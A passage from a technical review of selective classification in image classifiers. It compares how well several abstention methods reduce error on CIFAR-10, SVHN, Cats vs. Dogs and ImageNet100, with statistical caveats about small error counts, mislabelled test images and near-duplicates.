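| 80% | 0.69 (0.68) | 0.58 (0.55) | 0.39 (0.35) | 0.56 (0.46) | 0.41 (0.15) | 0.42 | 0 |
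| 70% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0 |

The largest proportional disagreement in the three tables is for self-adaptive training at 80% coverage on this dataset, where the original error was 0.15% and the 2022 error was 0.41%. In the original figures, self-adaptive training made fewer than half as many errors as SelectiveNet at this coverage, but in the 2022 figures SelectiveNet is slightly ahead. Chance could account for much of the change, because at 80% coverage of the 5,000 test photographs, these rates correspond to about six and sixteen wrong answers.

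The full-coverage errors also differ. Rabanser and colleagues write that they matched their networks' accuracy to the levels in the self-adaptive training paper. They came close on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but on Cats vs. Dogs their full-coverage error for self-adaptive training was 3.45%, compared with 3.01% in that paper. The two teams may also have split this dataset differently.

The Deep Gamblers paper shows how unsteady the low-coverage figures are. Liu and colleagues used held-out images to pick a separate network for each coverage. On Cats vs. Dogs, the network they picked for 85% coverage had an error of 0.24%, while the one for 80% coverage had an error of 0.46%, almost twice as high even though it abstained more. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to chance, noting that the network that did best on the held-out images for 80% coverage was one of the worst on the test set.

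### The error rate in each slice

Geifman and El-Yaniv reported results for softmax response in coverage steps of five percentage points, which is fine enough to calculate the marginal error rate, the error rate on the images given up at each step. They didn't publish these rates, so the ones below are calculated from their selective risks with the formula given earlier. On CIFAR-10, wrong answers make up 6.79% of all images at full coverage and 0.95 × 4.55 = 4.32% at 95% coverage. The 5% of images given up between the two therefore include wrong answers equal to 2.47% of all images, a marginal error rate of 49%.

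| Slice given up | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Cats vs. Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% to 95% | 49% | 38% | 35% |
| 95% to 90% | 34% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% to 85% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| 85% to 80% | 13% | 2% | 3% |
| 80% to 75% | 7% | not measured | not measured |
| 75% to 70% | 4% | not measured | not measured |

These rates are less certain than the risks used to calculate them, because each is a small difference divided by a small slice. The published uncertainty of the CIFAR-10 risk at 85% coverage is 0.09 points. A change of that size would raise the rate in one neighbouring slice by 1.5 points and lower the rate in the other by the same amount, so the 22% and 13% might be 20% and 15%. The steady decline down each column is much larger than that.

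All three curves fall steeply at first because the classifier is wrong much more often than average on the images it is least confident about. On CIFAR-10, the first slice has an error rate of 49%, about seven times the full-coverage error, and dropping it lowers the selective risk by 2.24 points. The slice between 75% and 70% coverage has an error rate of only 4%, and dropping it lowers the risk by 0.21 points. The risk still falls because 4% is well above the 0.63% error at 75% coverage, but each further abstention lowers it by less.

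Lowering coverage also discards correct answers. In the first slice on CIFAR-10, the classifier loses about one correct answer for each error it avoids. Between 75% and 70% coverage, it loses about 27 per error. This ratio rises faster on SVHN, reaching about 46 between 85% and 80% coverage.

Error flattens earliest on SVHN because the 5% of images that softmax response ranks least confident contain 59% of the network's errors, compared with 49% on Cats vs. Dogs and 36% on CIFAR-10. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of SVHN images removes three quarters of the errors, so further abstention can remove few more.

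However, lower error at 95% coverage doesn't mean that the ranking is better at lower coverages. At 80% coverage, 15% of the original errors remain among the answers on both SVHN and Cats vs. Dogs, compared with 12% on CIFAR-10. The 2022 softmax-response figures show the difference more clearly because they go down to 70% coverage for all three datasets. At 70%, 5% of the errors remain on CIFAR-10, compared with about 13% on SVHN and 12% on Cats vs. Dogs. SVHN and Cats vs. Dogs seem to have a small group of errors that the network makes with high confidence, some of which may be labeling mistakes, while CIFAR-10 has many images on which the network is moderately unsure.

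A plot in the SelectiveNet paper suggests what that band contains. Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted the internal features of a network trained for 70% coverage on CIFAR-10, placing images with similar features close together. Among the rejected images, aeroplanes, ships and birds were mixed up with one another, and so were cats, dogs, deer, horses and frogs. An image can be doubtful in many ways when a dataset has several groups of similar-looking classes. This is only a plausible reading, since the plot comes from SelectiveNet and Geifman and El-Yaniv made no such plot for SVHN.

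### The distance to the oracle curve

With the 2022 networks for softmax response, an oracle that rejects every wrong answer first would reach zero error at 93.9% coverage on CIFAR-10, 97.3% on SVHN and 96.5% on Cats vs. Dogs. None of the six methods reaches zero error on any dataset, even at 70% coverage.

On CIFAR-10 at 95% coverage, the oracle has an error of 1.13%, checkpoint disagreement 3.24% and softmax response 4.48%. The oracle abstains on 5.0% of all images that would otherwise have been misclassified, compared with 3.0% for checkpoint disagreement and 1.8% for softmax response. The gap in selective risk between softmax response and the oracle is widest at the coverage where the oracle's error reaches zero, and is about 4.1 points there, judging by the figures on either side. It then narrows to 2.78 points at 90% coverage and 0.47 at 70%, because softmax response keeps improving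 while the oracle stays at zero.

On SVHN and Cats vs. Dogs, the oracle makes no errors at 95% coverage or below, so each selective risk in the tables at those coverages is also the distance to the oracle. Softmax response comes closest to the oracle on SVHN, within 1.15 points at 95% coverage and 0.82 at 90%, but SVHN also had the fewest errors at full coverage. At 95% coverage, softmax response removes 59% of the errors the oracle would remove on SVHN, 48% on Cats vs. Dogs and 36% on CIFAR-10.

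Much of the gap to the oracle on Cats vs. Dogs is impossible for any method to close. If a rule could pick out, from the photographs alone, a group on which the classifier was wrong more than half the time, reversing its answers for that group would improve the classifier. A two-class classifier that can't be improved this way is wrong on at most half of any group a rule can pick out, so abstaining on 5% of photographs avoids errors on at most 2.5% of all photographs. With a full-coverage error of 3.48%, the selective risk at 95% coverage is therefore at least 1.03%, while the oracle's is zero. Deep Gamblers, self-adaptive training and checkpoint disagreement, at 1.43% to 1.51%, are much closer to this limit than to the oracle.

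The same limit would allow an error of zero at 93% coverage, so it can't explain the errors that remain at 90% and below. Those must come from photographs that the network labels wrongly but ranks above many it labels correctly. Rabanser and Papernot tested one source of such errors using a version of CIFAR-10 in which several people had labelled each image. The curves showed lower accuracy for the images on which the labellers disagreed most, as one would expect if part of the distance to the oracle comes from the images themselves.

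### Where the methods separate

The differences between the six methods depend heavily on coverage. The next table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error in the 2022 figures.

| Coverage | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Cats vs. Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 1.24 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 1.04 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
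| 70% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

In absolute terms, the methods' error rates differ most at 95% and 90% coverage, and on CIFAR-10 they are nearly equal by 70%. But the relative gap on CIFAR-10 grows, with the worst method having about 1.4 times the error of the best at 95% coverage and about 1.6 times at 70%. At 70% coverage, the choice of method therefore makes little difference to the number of errors per thousand answers, though it may still matter to someone who needs the error rate to be as close to zero as possible.

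Most of the difference between methods on CIFAR-10 comes from the first 5% of images they reject. Of the images rejected between 100% and 95% coverage, the share misclassified is about 60% for checkpoint disagreement, 58% for self-adaptive training, 56% for Deep Gamblers, 45% for SelectiveNet and 36% for softmax response. Softmax response partly catches up later because it still has more errors to remove. Between 90% and 80% coverage, 17% of the images it rejects are misclassified, compared with 11% for checkpoint disagreement.

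Checkpoint disagreement, self-adaptive training and Deep Gamblers have the lowest errors on all three datasets at 95% and 90% coverage, and softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout have the highest. SelectiveNet's rank varies more. On CIFAR-10 its error is closer to that of softmax response than to the leaders' at 95% coverage, but it is the lowest at 70%. On Cats vs. Dogs it moves from fourth place at 95% to first at 80%. On SVHN it stays fourth at every coverage, so the results only partly fit the idea that a network trained for a particular coverage gains most when it may abstain on many images.

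The order within the leading group is not reliable. At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, the three errors are 0.64%, 0.65% and 0.66%, and the preprint contains an unexplained variation larger than these differences. Rabanser and colleagues tested how much checkpoint disagreement depends on early checkpoints by using only the last part of training. With the last 10% of checkpoints, the full-coverage error was 6.20% instead of 6.07% on CIFAR-10, and 2.92% instead of 2.68% on SVHN. The choice of checkpoints shouldn't affect these figures, because the method always gives the finished network's answer and rejects nothing at full coverage. Perhaps they retrained the networks for this test. Whatever the cause, it could also produce a difference of 0.1 points between two methods at high coverage.

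Checkpoint disagreement also used far more computation than the other methods in these experiments. The team trained for 300 passes through the data and saved a checkpoint after every 50 batches of 128 images, producing more than 2,300 checkpoints on CIFAR-10. Scoring a new image with all of them takes one forward pass per checkpoint. They found that 25 to 50 checkpoints gave very competitive results, and that using hundreds helped mainly at very low error rates.

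The preprint also tests three scores designed to detect images of a different kind from the training data. On CIFAR-10, the energy score, which is calculated from the logits, had a lower error than softmax response at 95% coverage (3.99%) but a much higher one at 70% (0.83%, compared with 0.47%). The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features are from the average for the nearest class, was about level with softmax response at 95% but much worse at 70%. On SVHN, both of these scores were worse than softmax response at every coverage below 100%.

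The third score, ODIN, raises the softmax temperature and slightly alters the image before taking the largest probability. With ODIN, the classifier's error on CIFAR-10 was 6.04% at 95% coverage and 6.01% at about 89%. Rejecting images at random would have given 6.07%. A score that detects unfamiliar images well can still be almost no help in finding errors on familiar ones.

### Results on other networks

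The ranking of the methods changes with the network. Rabanser and colleagues also used ResNet-32 to compare their method with one-sided prediction. This network was less accurate than VGG-16 on all three datasets. The selective risks, in per cent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | One-sided prediction | Checkpoint disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
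| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 9.58 | 11.07 | 10.81 | 9.74 | 9.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 6.52 | 6.45 | 6.14 | 4.67 | 4.16 |
| SVHN | 100% | 3.86 | 4.27 | 4.03 | 4.27 | 4.11 |
| SVHN | 90% | 1.04 | 1.31 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 100% | 5.72 | 7.36 | 6.16 | 5.93 | 5.18 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 90% | 2.28 | 3.30 | 2.50 | 1.74 | 1.87 |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 with softmax response had a higher error rate at 90% coverage than VGG-16 had at full coverage. Using the more accurate network therefore reduced error more than letting ResNet-32 abstain on a tenth of the images.

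At 90% coverage with VGG-16, SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers had lower error than softmax response on every dataset. With ResNet-32, both had higher error on SVHN and Cats vs. Dogs, but their full-coverage errors were also higher, so the comparison is less even than with VGG-16. One-sided prediction performed similarly to checkpoint disagreement, and slightly better on Cats vs. Dogs.

The softmax-response baseline on CIFAR-10 looks strange in this experiment. Its error at about 95% coverage was 8.74%, which, together with the figures in the table, implies that it was wrong on about 26% of the least confident slice of images but about 51% of the next slice. Either softmax response ranked the low-confidence images badly or something went wrong in the measurement. In both cases, the large gap between it and the leading methods is poor evidence about softmax response in general.

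For the 2025 journal version, Rabanser and colleagues used ResNet-18 and extended the CIFAR-10 results to much lower coverages. They tested a modified form of self-adaptive training that uses a loss encouraging confident predictions and replaces the abstain output with softmax response. They also added an ensemble of ten networks and aligned the full-coverage accuracy of all methods. These are the selective risks, converted from the published accuracies.

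| Coverage | Softmax response | Modified self-adaptive training | Checkpoint disagreement | Ensemble | Ensemble with checkpoint disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

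At 90% coverage the methods are within half a point of each other, and the gaps widen as coverage falls, because softmax response stops improving at about 70% coverage while the others keep improving. This is the reverse of the pattern with VGG-16, so whether the choice of method matters more at high or low coverage depends on the network. For a user who will reject only a tenth of the inputs, these results give little reason to replace softmax response, although the 2022 results give a good one.

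The later figures are no better than the earlier ones in absolute terms. At 80% coverage, the ten-network ensemble had an error of 1.3%, while a single VGG-16 with softmax response had 1.05% in both the 2019 and 2022 experiments. ResNet-18 is an old architecture, and here it was less accurate than VGG-16 at full coverage. Large networks first trained on other image collections can label more than 99% of CIFAR-10 correctly, so none of these curves describes the best classifiers available.

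Gogulapati's 2026 ResNet-18 had nearly the same full-coverage error, yet with plain softmax response its selective risk was within 0.1 points of the ten-network ensemble's at 90%, 80% and 70% coverage. It used only one network and one forward pass per image. The training recipe may therefore matter as much as the method of abstaining, although these figures come from a single run.

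## How many errors lie behind the percentages

Many of the gaps between methods at low coverage are about a tenth of a percentage point, which can be a handful of images. At 70% coverage, a classifier answers 7,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured a selective risk of 0.42% for softmax response at that coverage, or about 29 errors, and 0.32% for SelectiveNet, or about 22. Here are the error counts at the lowest coverage they tested on each dataset.

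| Dataset and coverage | Images answered | Softmax response | SelectiveNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 70% | 7,000 | 0.42%, 29 errors | 0.32%, 22 errors |
| SVHN, 80% | 20,826 | 0.61%, 127 errors | 0.53%, 110 errors |
| Cats vs. Dogs, 80% | 4,000 | 0.68%, 27 errors | 0.35%, 14 errors |

The SelectiveNet paper lists the CIFAR-10 gap as an improvement of 23.88%, a precision that seven images cannot support.

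A test set is a sample, and another 10,000 images from the same source would give different counts. When errors are rare, the standard deviation of their number is roughly the square root of the number expected, so 29 errors could easily have been 24 or 34. Wilson's method gives a range of true error rates that are compatible with a measured rate r̂ on n answered images:

(r̂ + z²/2n ± z√(r̂(1 − r̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

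The 95% confidence range for the error rate (z = 1.96) is 0.29% to 0.59% for softmax response and 0.21% to 0.48% for SelectiveNet. Each range includes the other method's measured rate. If the two methods had separate test sets, each would need to answer about 28,000 images for a gap of 0.10 percentage points to exceed 1.96 standard deviations.

### Two methods on the same images

Separate ranges overstate the uncertainty in this comparison because both methods classified the same images. An unusually hard test set raises both error counts, and a mislabeled image may count against both methods. Only images on which exactly one method errs can show which is better, so the comparison needs a paired test.

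Let b be the number of images that only softmax response got wrong, and c the number that only SelectiveNet got wrong, not counting abstentions as wrong answers. If both methods answer 7,000 images, the gap in selective risk is (b − c)/7,000. If their true risks are equal, each of the b + c images is equally likely to be an error by either method. McNemar's test calculates how often b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b to c.

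A table of error rates limits the possible values of b and c but doesn't determine them. If the two methods share s errors, b is 29 − s and c is 22 − s.

| Errors in common | Only softmax response wrong | Only SelectiveNet wrong | Chance of a split this uneven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29 | 22 | 40% |
| 15 | 14 | 7 | 19% |
| 20 | 9 | 2 | 6.5% |
| 21 | 8 | 1 | 3.9% |

The CIFAR-10 gap would therefore be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if softmax response also made at least 21 of SelectiveNet's 22 errors. On SVHN, the two methods would have to share about 86 errors for the gap to be significant. On Cats vs. Dogs, two shared errors would be enough, so the evidence for a gap is the strongest of the three despite the small test set. These calculations treat the published averages as if they came from one network per method.

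At higher coverage, some gaps are clear even without a paired comparison. In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10 at 95% coverage, softmax response made about 426 errors and self-adaptive training about 315. The difference of about 111 errors is four times the standard deviation expected if each method had been tested on a separate test set.

### What the ± figures measure

Geifman and El-Yaniv report a selective risk of 0.32% ± 0.01 for SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10 at 70% coverage. The 0.32% is an average over three training runs. The margin appears to be one standard error, and it reflects how much the result depends on the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. At 70% coverage the network accepts 7,000 images, so 0.01 percentage points is less than one image. A new test set would typically change the number of errors by four or five, or 0.07 points. The margin doesn't include this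 variation, because all three networks classified the same test images.

Three runs also give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between training runs. A 95% interval from three runs extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, compared with about two with many runs. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, used five runs on CIFAR-10, which reduces the multiplier to 2.8, but the interval still doesn't account for variation from the choice of test images.

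The margins for Deep Gamblers combine the randomness of training with the effect of changing o. Liu and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the test errors of three networks, one trained with the chosen value of o and two with the neighbouring values in their search. On Cats vs. Dogs, the chosen value of 2.0 was the highest they tried, so it had a neighbour on only one side. Their tables print these margins beside those of SelectiveNet, but the two measure different things, so whether they overlap is weak evidence of which method is better.

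Deep Gamblers also used fewer test images. Liu and colleagues took 5,000 validation images from the SVHN test set and 2,000 from each of the other two test sets, and used them to choose o. This is legitimate if the reported errors exclude those images, as the description suggests, but it leaves only 3,000 test photographs for Cats vs. Dogs. At 80% coverage the classifier labels 2,400 of them, so its selective risk of 0.46% is about 11 errors. The network chosen for 85% coverage has a selective risk of 0.24%, which is about six errors.

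These counts support Liu and colleagues' explanation that the higher error at 80% coverage was due to chance. The team chose among five values of o using 1,600 answered validation photographs, where an error rate of 0.46% means about seven mistakes, give or take three. With counts this small, the network with the fewest mistakes can easily be the wrong choice.

### Wrong labels in the test sets

Selective risk measures answers against the dataset's labels, so a correct answer to a mislabelled image counts as an error. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten datasets, including CIFAR-10 but not SVHN or Cats vs. Dogs. They obtained class probabilities for each test image from a network that had not trained on that image, and used them to estimate how many labels were wrong. They then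 flagged that many images, starting with those where the label's probability was furthest below another class's. Five paid workers looked at each flagged image, and the label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it.

On CIFAR-10, the procedure flagged 275 images and the workers rejected 54 labels, or 0.54% of the test set. For 18 of these 54 images, a majority chose the class that the network had predicted. These 18 are the only clear cases where a classifier could be right and still be marked wrong. For four others, a majority chose neither that class nor the original label, and for the remaining 32 there was no majority. The true number of wrong labels may be higher, because nobody checked the images that the procedure didn't flag.

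Even 18 wrong labels are a lot at low coverage. A classifier that recognised every image correctly, and answered all 18 of the mislabelled ones at 70% coverage, would still have a selective risk of 0.26%. Feng and colleagues measured 0.27% for self-adaptive training at that coverage, which is 19 errors.

Wrong labels could therefore account for nearly all the remaining errors, but only if the classifier answers the mislabeled images. There is some reason to doubt this, since the workers upheld the label on 221 of the 275 flagged images, which means the network was wrong in most cases where it strongly disagreed with the label.

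In *On the Labeling Correctness in Computer Vision Datasets*, Al-Rawi and Karatzas (2018) trained 118 VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and looked for test images on which all of them agreed. The networks unanimously gave the dataset's label to 5,734 images and a different label to nine. A selective classifier that answered only when the networks were unanimous would have a coverage of 57.4% and a selective risk of 0.16%. Al-Rawi and Karatzas inspected the nine images and found that most had wrong labels, including a frog labelled as a cat.

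With the same rule, the classifier answers 21,016 SVHN images (80.7% coverage) and gets 129 wrong. Its selective risk is 0.61%, the same as Geifman and El-Yaniv measured for softmax response at 80% coverage. Al-Rawi and Karatzas describe such errors as a mix of wrong labels and confusing images, but do not count each kind. If half were wrong labels, those errors alone would keep selective risk at about 0.3%, which could help explain why error flattens early.

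Their examples from the SVHN test set include a 3 labelled as a 0 and a crop with more than one digit. In the training set, they list two consecutive images, a 5 labelled as a 9 and a 9 labelled as a 5, probably because somebody swapped the digits of one house number.

These judgements depend on how strict the judge is. Müller and Markert (2019), in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*, considered their standard for calling an image mislabelled stricter than Al-Rawi and Karatzas's. They kept the dataset's label whenever they were in doubt. They found only seven questionable labels among the 150 most suspicious training images in CIFAR-100.

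For Cats vs. Dogs, the evidence is indirect. According to the dataset card on Hugging Face, staff and volunteers at thousands of animal shelters in the United States classified the photographs, presumably with the animal in front of them. *Asirra*, by Elson, Douceur and colleagues, describes the test the photographs come from, which was designed to tell people from computers. People had to pick out the cats among 12 photographs, and they succeeded 99.6% of the time.

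If that figure refers to a single attempt, and mistakes are independent, people disagreed with the label on only about 0.03% of photographs. That is one or two of the 4,000 answered at 80% coverage, too few to explain SelectiveNet's 14 errors. If people had two attempts, they could have disagreed with the label on about 0.5% of photographs and still had the same success rate, which would be more than enough to explain the errors. We can't tell from the success rate alone how much wrong labels matter on this dataset.

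Wrong labels can also favour the worse of two classifiers. One that confidently recognises the mislabelled frog is marked wrong, while one that has low confidence abstains and avoids the error. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting or removing the wrong labels didn't change the ranking of models at full coverage. But the 54 disputed images equal less than a tenth of VGG-16's errors at full coverage and more than twice SelectiveNet's at 70% coverage, so the ranking at low coverage is more vulnerable to them.

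### Near-duplicates

Some test images are too easy because the training set contains almost the same picture. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a trained network's features to find the closest training image to each CIFAR-10 test image, and one person judged the closest pairs. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate in the test set, together 3.25% of the test images. No pair was identical pixel for pixel, and most were differently processed versions of the same photograph. Recht and colleagues had earlier reported an 8% overlap with the training set.

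A ResNet-110 network classified all 286 images correctly, although its error rate on the whole test set was 5.3%. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the error rates of six networks rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points. Memorised duplicates explain only part of this rise. ResNet-110 made 51 more errors after at most 325 replacements, so it got at least 16% of the new images wrong. At its usual error rate, it would have got only about 17 of them wrong, so the new images must have been harder than the rest of the test set.

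Duplicates far outnumber wrong labels but have less effect on selective risk at low coverage. If SelectiveNet answers all 286 duplicates correctly at 70% coverage, removing them leaves 22 errors in 6,714 answers instead of 22 in 7,000, which raises the selective risk from 0.31% to 0.33%.

*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) similarly reports that, for large networks first trained on other image collections, removing test images that nearly matched images in those collections barely changed the results.

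No comparable count of duplicates seems to exist for SVHN or Cats vs. Dogs. SVHN's official training and test sets also come from different distributions, though *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* found that this has little effect on classification.

### Have the datasets stopped being useful?

Feng and colleagues argued that CIFAR-10 is saturated for research on selective classification. The error is already below 1% at 80% coverage and about 0.3% at 70%, which discourages researchers from testing lower coverages, where methods might differ. They reported that the improvements in earlier papers were 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. In their experiments at 70% coverage, self-adaptive training had an error of 0.27% and their modified version had 0.23%, a difference of three images. They considered such differences too small to support a conclusion.

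Their experiments left out SVHN and Cats vs. Dogs, but the argument applies to them at least as well. At 80% coverage, softmax response's error is below 0.7% on both datasets, and Cats vs. Dogs has half as many test images as CIFAR-10.

The argument is weaker at high coverage, where methods can differ by more than 100 errors on CIFAR-10. It also depends on the network's confidence ranking its answers well. CIFAR-10 can still reveal a poor ranking, even if it can't separate several good ones. With the 2025 ResNet-18 networks at 50% coverage, softmax response made about 70 errors and checkpoint disagreement made about 10.

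The harder datasets that Feng and colleagues proposed give larger error counts. On Stanford Cars at 70% coverage, self-adaptive training made about 1,200 errors and their modified version made about 890. But the counts become small again at low coverage. ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, has 5,000 evaluation images, so a classifier answers 500 at 10% coverage. The error rates they report at that coverage, 0.32% and 0.12%, average 1.6 and 0.6 errors per run. Wrong labels are also more common in ImageNet, where Northcutt and colleagues found them on 5.8% of the validation images.

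The best networks on CIFAR-10 are more than 99% accurate, so even at full coverage they make fewer than 100 errors on the test set, which has 54 disputed labels. Müller and Markert wrote in 2019 that the best error rates were already below estimates of the label noise. However, the general estimate they quote for real datasets, about 5%, is nearly ten times the rate Northcutt and colleagues later found in CIFAR-10. For a network this accurate, much of the risk-coverage curve could depend on where the disputed images fall in the confidence ranking.

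## Whether the gains come from better selection or a better classifier

A network trained to abstain can beat an ordinary network at 80% coverage for several reasons. Its learned selection output, such as SelectiveNet's selection head or the abstain output of Deep Gamblers, may be better than softmax response at identifying wrong answers. The network may make fewer mistakes at full coverage, which leaves fewer to reject. Or the loss used to train it may change the class probabilities so that softmax response itself ranks the images better. The reason matters in practice because, if the class probabilities are responsible, one can train with that loss and then discard the selection output.

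### Keeping the network and replacing its selection output

Feng and colleagues trained SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training in the usual way, then ranked the images by softmax response instead of the learned output. They ignored SelectiveNet's selection head, and for the other two methods they dropped the abstain output and recomputed the softmax over the real classes. The network's predicted labels stay the same, so any change in error at a given coverage comes from selecting different images.

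Their main results come from training a 34-layer ResNet on ImageNet100 three times with each method. The table gives selective risk in per cent. The figure before each arrow uses the method's own selection output, and the figure after it uses softmax response. They trained the plain network with ordinary cross-entropy and used softmax response for it throughout.

| Coverage | Plain network | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
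| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 14.32 | 13.77 | 13.49 | 13.58 |
| 90% | 8.96 | 9.44 → 7.89 | 8.42 → 8.11 | 8.80 → 8.04 |
| 80% | 4.99 | 6.00 → 4.47 | 5.21 → 4.52 | 5.20 → 4.46 |
| 70% | 2.83 | 3.38 → 2.21 | 3.30 → 2.58 | 2.71 → 2.33 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.05 → 0.85 | 1.55 → 1.31 | 1.18 → 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.04 → 0.64 | 1.09 → 0.96 | 0.67 → 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 48.87 → 47.10 | 1.03 → 0.90 | 0.48 → 0.46 |
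| 10% | 0.20 | 99.00 → 99.00 | 0.80 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.12 |

At 80% coverage, the swap lowers SelectiveNet's error from 6.00% to 4.47%, or from 240 wrong answers to 179 among the 4,000 images answered. Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training each make just under 30 fewer errors. With their own selection outputs, all three did worse at this coverage than the plain network, although they were more accurate at full coverage, so the learned outputs made their results worse here.

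The effect is clearer on Food101, which has 25,250 test images of 101 kinds of dish. At 70% coverage, the swap reduced the error of self-adaptive training from 4.89% to 3.52%, or about 240 fewer wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues explain this by noting that a selection output has its own weights, which can fail on new images even when the rest of the network works well. In their examples from SelectiveNet at 80% coverage, the selection head accepted some images that the prediction head had labelled wrongly with low confidence, and rejected others labelled correctly with high confidence.

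On CIFAR-10, selecting by softmax response instead of a method's own output changes the error little. At 90% coverage, Deep Gamblers had an error of 2.27% with its own output and 2.16% with softmax response. At 70%, its own output was better, with 0.30% against 0.43%, a difference of nine images. The published spread between runs is 0.00 at every coverage, which suggests that these figures come from a single network. Pugnana and colleagues made the same change to SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training. At a target coverage of 80%, SelectiveNet's error fell from 2.8% to 2.6%, and that of self-adaptive training rose from 2.0% to 2.2%.

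Discarding the abstain output of Deep Gamblers is risky in theory. With two classes, the best solution to its loss gives the less likely class zero probability whenever it gives any to abstaining. Dropping the abstain output and rescaling would then give the more likely class a probability of 1 on every such image, so these images could no longer be ranked by confidence. Real networks evidently stay far enough from that solution for their class outputs to remain useful, at least on ImageNet100.

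### How much accuracy explains

Feng and colleagues conclude that the special losses produce a "more generalizable" classifier, citing the full-coverage figures in the first row of the table. But a network can generalise better by making fewer mistakes or by giving its mistakes lower confidence, and these affect the risk-coverage curve differently.

A rough calculation separates the effect of higher accuracy from that of better ranking. At 80% coverage, the plain network on ImageNet100 still makes 27.9% of the errors it made at full coverage. If the same share remained for self-adaptive training, whose full-coverage error is 13.58%, its selective risk would be 4.73%. Its actual risk with softmax response was 4.46%. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for about half of its advantage over the plain network's 4.99%, and better ranking for the rest. For Deep Gamblers, accuracy accounts for about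 60%. The calculation isn't possible for SelectiveNet, which used a separate network for each coverage, because the full-coverage error of the network trained for 80% is unknown.

The whole advantage is about 20 fewer errors in 4,000 answers, so these shares are very uncertain. The advantage disappears for Deep Gamblers at lower coverages, where its network made more errors than the plain one at 50% and 30% coverage even after the swap.

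In the 2022 rerun on CIFAR-10, Rabanser and colleagues matched the full-coverage errors to within 0.07 points. At 95% coverage, self-adaptive training still had an error of 3.32%, compared with 4.48% for softmax response on an ordinary network, which is stronger evidence that accuracy doesn't fully explain the gains. Each method used its own selection output, so the rerun alone can't show whether the advantage came from that output or from the class probabilities. The swaps on CIFAR-10 suggest it came from the class probabilities, which ranked images about as well as the learned outputs did on the same networks.

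The 2025 journal version of that work comes closer to a direct test. It compares an ordinary ResNet-18 with one trained using modified self-adaptive training. Both had the same full-coverage error and used softmax response, but at 50% coverage the ordinary network made about 70 errors and the other about 15. Neither a selection output nor higher accuracy can have caused this gap. Of the three explanations, only better ranking by the class probabilities is consistent with both this comparison and the swap.

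A loss designed for abstention may not be necessary to get such a ranking. The modified training gave no benefit at 90% or 80% coverage in that experiment, and Gogulapati's ResNet-18, with ordinary training and nearly the same accuracy, made only 8 errors at 50% coverage. The ordinary network in the 2025 comparison may have ranked its predictions unusually poorly.

Rabanser and Papernot also compared training methods in 2025, on CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. They measured the area between each network's curve and the oracle curve for its own full-coverage accuracy, which removes part of the effect of accuracy. Self-adaptive training reduced this area slightly compared with ordinary training and softmax response, and ensembles of five networks reduced it most. Networks with more capacity also came closer to their oracle curves, so accuracy and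 ranking tend to improve together. Rabanser and Papernot warn that self-adaptive training changes both accuracy and ranking, which makes it hard to tell how much of a gain comes from each.

### Rewarding decided probabilities

If the class probabilities do the ranking, one can try to improve them directly. Feng and colleagues did this by adding a term to the loss:

L_new = L + βH(p)

Here L is the loss of the original method, H(p) is the entropy of the network's output for the image, and β is usually 0.01. The entropy term makes the loss lower when the output is concentrated on one class. The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on both labelled and unlabelled images. Unlabelled images contribute nothing to an ordinary loss, but an entropy term lets the network learn from them. In selective classification, images on which the network is likely to abstain also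 have little weight in the loss.

The entropy term is small. For an output spread evenly over 100 classes, the entropy and the cross-entropy are both ln 100, or about 4.6, so with β = 0.01 the term adds 0.046 to the loss. The term pushes the network towards confident predictions. On a training image, the cross-entropy adds to this push if the network gives the right class the highest probability and counteracts it if a wrong class has the highest. This may be how the term improves the ranking of images by confidence, since raising confidence equally on every image would leave the order unchanged.

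The entropy term worked best when the abstain output was also replaced. On ImageNet100 at 80% coverage, self-adaptive training had an error of 5.20%. Adding the entropy term alone reduced this to 5.03%, replacing the abstain output alone reduced it to 4.46%, and doing both reduced it to 3.90%. Full-coverage error fell only from 13.58% to 13.18%, so most of the term's benefit on this dataset came from better ranking.

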